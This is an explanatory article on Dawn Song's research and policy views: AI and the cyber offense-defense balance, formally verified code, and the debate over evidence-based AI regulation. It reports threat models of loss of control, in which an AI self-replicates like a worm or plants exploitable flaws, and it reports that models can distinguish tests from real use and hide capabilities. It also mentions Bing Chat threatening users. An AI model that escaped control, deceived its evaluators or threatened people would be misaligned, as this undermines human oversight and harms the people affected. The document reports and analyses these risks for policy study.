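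Before the launch, each Glasswing firm disclosed an average of 29 vulnerabilities a month. After it, their disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month. The rise was largest for high-impact flaws and was not limited to the kinds that AI finds most easily. A test using a mock launch date one year earlier showed no effect, which makes it less likely that existing differences between the two groups explain the result. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the rise was only about 40 percent when the Glasswing firms were compared with 26 large firms outside China over a period that ended in May.

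Mosk found no sign that publishing more flaws helped attackers, who also read the announcements. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell by about two thirds on some measures, but mainly because the firms disclosed more flaws. Public exploit code grew roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but the counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

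If defenders had found the flaws attackers were about to use, attackers should have exploited fewer zero-days, but the study found no such fall. Mosk suggests that any such effect would take time to appear, because attackers had probably prepared most of the 2026 zero-days before the launch. The result also fits the paper's suggestion that the two sides may find different flaws. If that is the main explanation, defenders could remove thousands of flaws and make attacks only slightly harder.

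Attackers didn't have Mythos Preview, so Glasswing tested what happens when defenders get a head start, one of the conditions under which Guo and colleagues expected the balance to shift toward defenders. It doesn't show what happens when both sides have the same model. The firms involved were also among the best-resourced defenders in the world, and the data don't cover hospitals that are slow to install fixes, which are central to the paper's argument. The firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the fixes, and Anthropic said that most of the more than 10,000 serious flaws its partners found in the first month were still undisclosed.

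Expert opinion still mostly agrees with Song about the near term. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects near-term advances to favour attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed national security professionals, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that 57 percent thought AI was helping attackers more in the near term. More than 80 percent also thought AI was very likely to improve every kind of cyber defence they were asked about.

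Other analysts are less sure that the question has a single answer. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that attackers and defenders have too many different goals for AI to make either side dominant overall. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that AI had historically helped defenders but warned that future models could change this. Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Large software makers with early access to strong models seem to be coping well, while organisations that patch slowly remain exposed, and nobody has measured the effect on them nearly as carefully.

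### Code that comes with a proof

In her 2025 talk, Song said that AI should help find and patch bugs, but that the most effective defence would be to write software without them. Her method is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification.

Suppose a routine copies an incoming message into a space of 100 bytes. A common flaw lets a longer message overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, which an attacker can use to take control of the program. A proof that the routine doesn't have this flaw covers every possible message, while testing covers only the messages someone tried.

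The specification here would be that the routine never writes outside the 100 bytes, numbered 0 to 99. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the copying loop repeats. Let i be the number of bytes copied so far, and let the invariant be i ≤ 100. It holds at the start, when i is 0. The routine copies another byte only if i is less than 100, and it writes that byte to position i, which is therefore at most 99. Then i increases by one, so it is still at most 100. The invariant holds throughout, so no message can make the routine write outside the 100 bytes.

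Real programs need thousands of such statements, and finding them has been slow work for specialists. Guo and colleagues note that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took tens of person-years to prove, and that proofs must be rewritten when the software changes. Language models can propose the invariants and proofs instead. A separate program called a proof checker accepts or rejects each step, and the model can try again, so even a model that is often wrong can be useful. Verification also avoids much of the equivalence-class problem, since a proof that a program has no overflow gives an attacker nothing to exploit. On old code, though, a failed proof can point to a real flaw, and attackers can look for those too.

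Ordinary AI-written code shows why this might be needed. Haynes (2026), in *two new models tested two key takeaways*, reports tests by the security company Endor Labs in which Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first. Its code passed the functional tests on 87.2 percent of tasks but the security tests on only 37.4 percent. Endor Labs sells security products, so it has an interest in such results, but a gap of about 50 points is hard to dismiss.

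Early evidence from Song's own group was discouraging. In 2025, Zhe Ye, Song and others published *VERINA*, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4 percent of the tasks and an adequate specification for 51 percent. Given one try, it produced a valid proof for only 3.6 percent.

Newer models would probably do much better. Single-try success on CyberGym rose from about 18 to 83 percent in about a year, and a proof checker gives a model the same kind of quick, reliable feedback that a crash does. If models can write most of the long, routine proofs that programs require, and redo them with little effort after each update, Song's remedy will become much more practical.

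Writing the specification would then be the harder part. A mathematician usually knows exactly which statement needs a proof, but the owner of a payroll system may never have written down who should be able to see which salary. A proof guarantees only what the specification covers, so a program can meet its specification and still let an unauthorized person in through a password-reset page that the specification omits. Such cases appear to be common. In Mosk's data, slightly more than half of the vulnerabilities that the Glasswing firms disclosed before the launch were of types that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. Finding those requires knowing how the software should behave.

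Old software is the other difficulty. Much of it is written in languages such as C, where memory errors are easy to make, and often nobody remembers why it works as it does. Guo and colleagues suggest using AI to translate such programs into safer languages, and a proof could show that the new version behaves like the old one. But some of the old behaviour is flawed, so someone still has to decide what to keep. The new program then needs the same testing and installation as any patch, and a hospital that takes 471 days to install a small fix is unlikely to replace a whole system faster.

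## How much evidence does she want before governments act on AI risk?

Song has signed documents about AI regulation that seem to conflict. At a meeting in Venice on 8 September 2024, she and other scientists called for international emergency plans against AI catastrophes. Sixteen days later, she and 16 colleagues published a proposal that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching rules about it. The positions are mostly compatible, because the proposal allows information-gathering rules and plans that take effect only under stated conditions. They still conflict over whether governments should act or wait by default when the evidence is unclear.

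### The case for precaution

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest case for precaution that Song has co-authored. She was the fourth of 25 authors, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Song and her co-authors warn of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems that act on their own.

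People could lose control of an AI system if it pursued a goal nobody intended. This may happen because developers reward behaviour they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they want, and no training data covers every situation the system will meet. If the system were also good at hacking and persuasion, it could copy itself across servers like a computer worm, or plant flaws in other people's code and exploit them later. Companies might also give up control voluntarily, since a firm that pays people to check its AI's decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. The authors think that, in the worst case, humanity could go extinct. They give no probability and admit that nobody knows how long it will take to develop the capabilities AI still lacks.

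They want preparation to start early because they think being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. They cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, and ask large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They say governments should register frontier models, require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and make developers give outside auditors access to a model's internals from the start of its development. They also want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, or to halt it until adequate protections exist.

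Two details matter for the comparison with Song's later proposal. Requirements would tighten automatically when AI reached set capability milestones and relax if progress slowed. Developers would also carry the burden of proof and, like makers of aircraft and medical devices, would have to prepare a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. The authors put the burden on developers because tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out.

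Stuart Russell, one of Song's co-authors, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the paper calls for strict government regulation, not voluntary codes. His summary is fair, but the emphasis is his own.

### Her other signatures and her own words

Song also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The website of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, lists her as a signatory of the statements from Oxford in 2023 and from Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Oxford signatories asked for coordinated action on safety research and governance, and those in Beijing and Venice made more specific requests.

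IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, signed in Beijing, proposed limits on development itself. It would prohibit AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators, along with AI that enables people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The cyber limit is hard to reconcile with Song's research. If finding a flaw and exploiting it are closely related skills, as she claims in her equivalence-class argument, a ban on the dangerous capability would also take a tool away from defenders.

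The Venice signatories put more weight on institutions. Their statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), calls for emergency preparedness agreements between states, a framework for assuring the safety of advanced systems, and research into ways to independently check safety claims made by developers and governments.

It is unclear whether Song signed the two later IDAIS statements, from Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. The London statement concerns her specialty. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the statement's signatories warned that groups with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

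Her advisory roles are weaker evidence of her opinions. She was a senior adviser on the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024) and the full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but she is not among the contributors to the 2026 edition. The series reviews evidence for governments and makes no policy recommendations.

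She also sat on the planning committee for the *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), an international list of research priorities, and on the steering committee for its successor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". On cyber misuse, it recommends harder tests of attack capabilities, tools that favour defenders and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also observes that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and concludes that better science won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. It appeared in July 2026, after Meta had hired Song, but lists her under Berkeley and says that contributors spoke for themselves.

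Signing a group statement shows only that Song could accept its text. Speaking for herself, she has concentrated on misuse. In a five-minute talk, *Impact of Frontier AI in the Landscape of Cyber Security*, she predicted that cybersecurity would be one of the biggest areas of AI risk, because attackers already have plenty of motives and AI lowers their costs. She added that the AI of the time helped attackers deceive people but was still of limited use for attacking machines. Her talk was more cautious and measurement-based about risk than the extinction statement, and closer to the proposal she published in September 2024.

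### What the 2024 proposal asks for

That proposal appeared during a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The legislature had passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to decide on it. On 24 September, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that experts did not agree on what evidence should count. They warned that passing significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good, but they didn't tell Newsom what to do. He vetoed the bill five days later.

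The 17 authors, with Song last in the list, set five priorities:

1. Understand the risks better, from discrimination and scams to biological weapons and extreme risks.
2. Make AI development more transparent, possibly with a registry of capable models. They point out that US and EU rules select models by the computing power used in training, and say there is no solid evidence for the thresholds.
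3. Build an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of actual harm, so that society has time to respond before AI crosses agreed red lines.
4. Develop technical defences, including new ways to build safe AI and stronger protection for ordinary computer systems.
5. Reduce the division between people who want strong regulation against extreme risks and people who want none.

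Research on the risks should measure marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as internet search engines. If testers instead compared each new model only with the previous one, they could overlook a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

The most disputed sentence says that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risk should meet a "high evidentiary standard". The paper defines neither phrase. A duty to register a model presumably isn't highly committal and a ban on releasing one presumably is, but a licensing requirement could be classed either way. The paper also doesn't say whether laboratory tests could meet the standard or whether someone must first suffer harm.

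Song and her co-authors propose a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. This is their most useful idea, because people who disagree about how likely a condition is can still agree on what to do if it occurs. The proposal has four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of policies, and the blueprint itself.

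### How a trigger might work

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the worry is that a model lets people with little training write working exploits. An outside laboratory collects 100 software flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. A group of novices with ordinary tools, including a search engine, exploits 10 of them. A similar group that also has the model exploits 40, so the marginal increase is 30 percentage points. Under the blueprint, the developer might have to report an increase of at least 25 points to the government and give maintainers of critical software 90 days' access before general release. Below 25 points, the developer would only have to keep testing.

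Someone who thinks fears of AI hacking are overblown can accept this rule, since they expect it never to apply. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily when it gave selected firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview. A blueprint with legal force would require that response.

The result is uncertain because 100 flaws is a small sample. If the two groups' results are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 19 to 41 points. That range includes 25, so the government couldn't prove that the increase is at least 25 points, and the developer couldn't prove that it is below 25. The rule would therefore apply only if the developer had the burden of proof.

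The two papers Song signed differ most on who bears the burden of proof. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors put it on developers. Bommasani and colleagues don't assign it explicitly, but a high evidentiary standard for policymakers most naturally puts it on the government. With more data, the choice sometimes stops mattering. With 1,000 flaws and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 26 to 34 points, and the rule would apply under either burden. But nobody can run 1,000 trials of a loss of control, so for that risk, whether governments act could depend entirely on who bears the burden.

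### The objection that evidence may come too late

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out that the clearest evidence of an AI catastrophe would be the catastrophe itself. Its writer liked the blueprint but thought it closely resembled existing if-then commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if its model is found to have a certain capability. The writer asked supporters of evidence-based policy to name concrete triggers, and suspected that those who refused simply wanted no regulation.

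The practical worry is timing, because legislators who start only after a model has crossed a tripwire might need another 24 months, by the article's estimate. CyberGym scores more than quadrupled in roughly half that time. The writer therefore favoured a law requiring companies to adopt and keep if-then commitments, without prescribing their contents, and noted that SB 1047 had taken that approach. Many people who called for evidence-based policy had opposed the bill.

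Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell develop the objection further in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels show people what they are eating.

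They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure more than those that are hard to measure, and a system can run safely for years before its first disaster. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used demands for more proof to delay regulation long after the danger was clear.

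Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence without presupposing any particular risk, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one. They would accept thresholds based on computing power for such rules, since the harm from a badly drawn threshold is unnecessary paperwork for some companies. A duty to write risk assessments also gives companies a reason to take the risks in them seriously, because they know a court may read what they wrote. Without that duty, they have a reason to keep their worries off paper.

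They criticize the 2024 proposal partly for being vague. They say its four milestones are too imprecise for anyone to tell when they have been met, and that a public database of AI risks arguably satisfied the first before the proposal appeared. They also accuse five of its 17 authors of not disclosing ties to companies that regulation might affect. Song is not one of the five, although she and Sanmi Koyejo, another author, founded Virtue AI in 2024. The company would not obviously benefit from delay, since it sells safety testing and rules that require testing would bring it customers.

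The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Krueger and Song were co-authors of the 2023 paper on extreme risks, Casper and colleagues thank Song for discussions, and Casper later helped lead the writing of the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

### How well the reply works

The 2024 proposal already contained part of an answer, since it recommended more transparency, incident reporting and early warning, all of which would produce evidence. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but object that the proposal gives regulators no particular role in most of it. They are largely right. It repeatedly lists what "we need" without specifying who must provide it, and although it favours transparency requirements, it calls for more research into which models they should cover.

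All 17 authors and three others revised the position in *Science* in July 2025. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, explained the change of emphasis in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), saying that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that governments are not paralysed by the lack of it. The new article drops the phrase "high evidentiary standard". It recommends that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices to officials and the public, and give companies incentives to have outsiders test models before release. It also recommends legal protection for independent researchers, because a serious test of a model's safeguards often involves jailbreaking it. Doing so usually breaks the developer's terms of service, and the researcher can lose their account or be sued. The article acknowledges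 the tobacco and fossil-fuel precedents and discloses the authors' company ties, including Song's with Virtue AI.

That accepts most of what Casper and colleagues wanted on process rules, but it does less to address risks that may give no usable warning. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may lock in useless rules if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait. It also reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. An early-warning system that relies on tests would then be least effective against a model that hides its capabilities.

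Evidence-based policy suits some risks much better than others. Cyberattacks happen every day, most do limited damage, and researchers can count them and measure the skills involved, so evidence should build up before the worst case arrives. A pandemic or a loss of control over AI might not be preceded by a similar series of small failures. Song's years in a field with plentiful evidence may explain why the approach appeals to her, but it works least well for the extreme risks she has signed statements about.

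### What governments have adopted

California has gone furthest in turning these ideas into American law. After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes for advice on frontier AI. All three also co-wrote the 2025 *Science* article. Their report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which contains all three. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The framework must explain how the company identifies catastrophic capabilities and what it does about them, but the company sets its own thresholds. This is close to what Transformer recommended, but some way short of a public blueprint. SB 53 also uses training computation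 to decide which models it covers, a kind of threshold that Song and her co-authors had said in 2024 lacked solid evidence.

Federal action has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord, signed in September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Meta is one of the six, but its signature is little evidence of Song's views, and the company parted ways with the Virtue AI staff within days of signing.

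Bills before Congress go further: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026. The evaluations would fit both of the positions Song has signed. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked for governments to have the power to block models, while the 2024 proposal would require supporters of that power to show strong evidence of the danger first.
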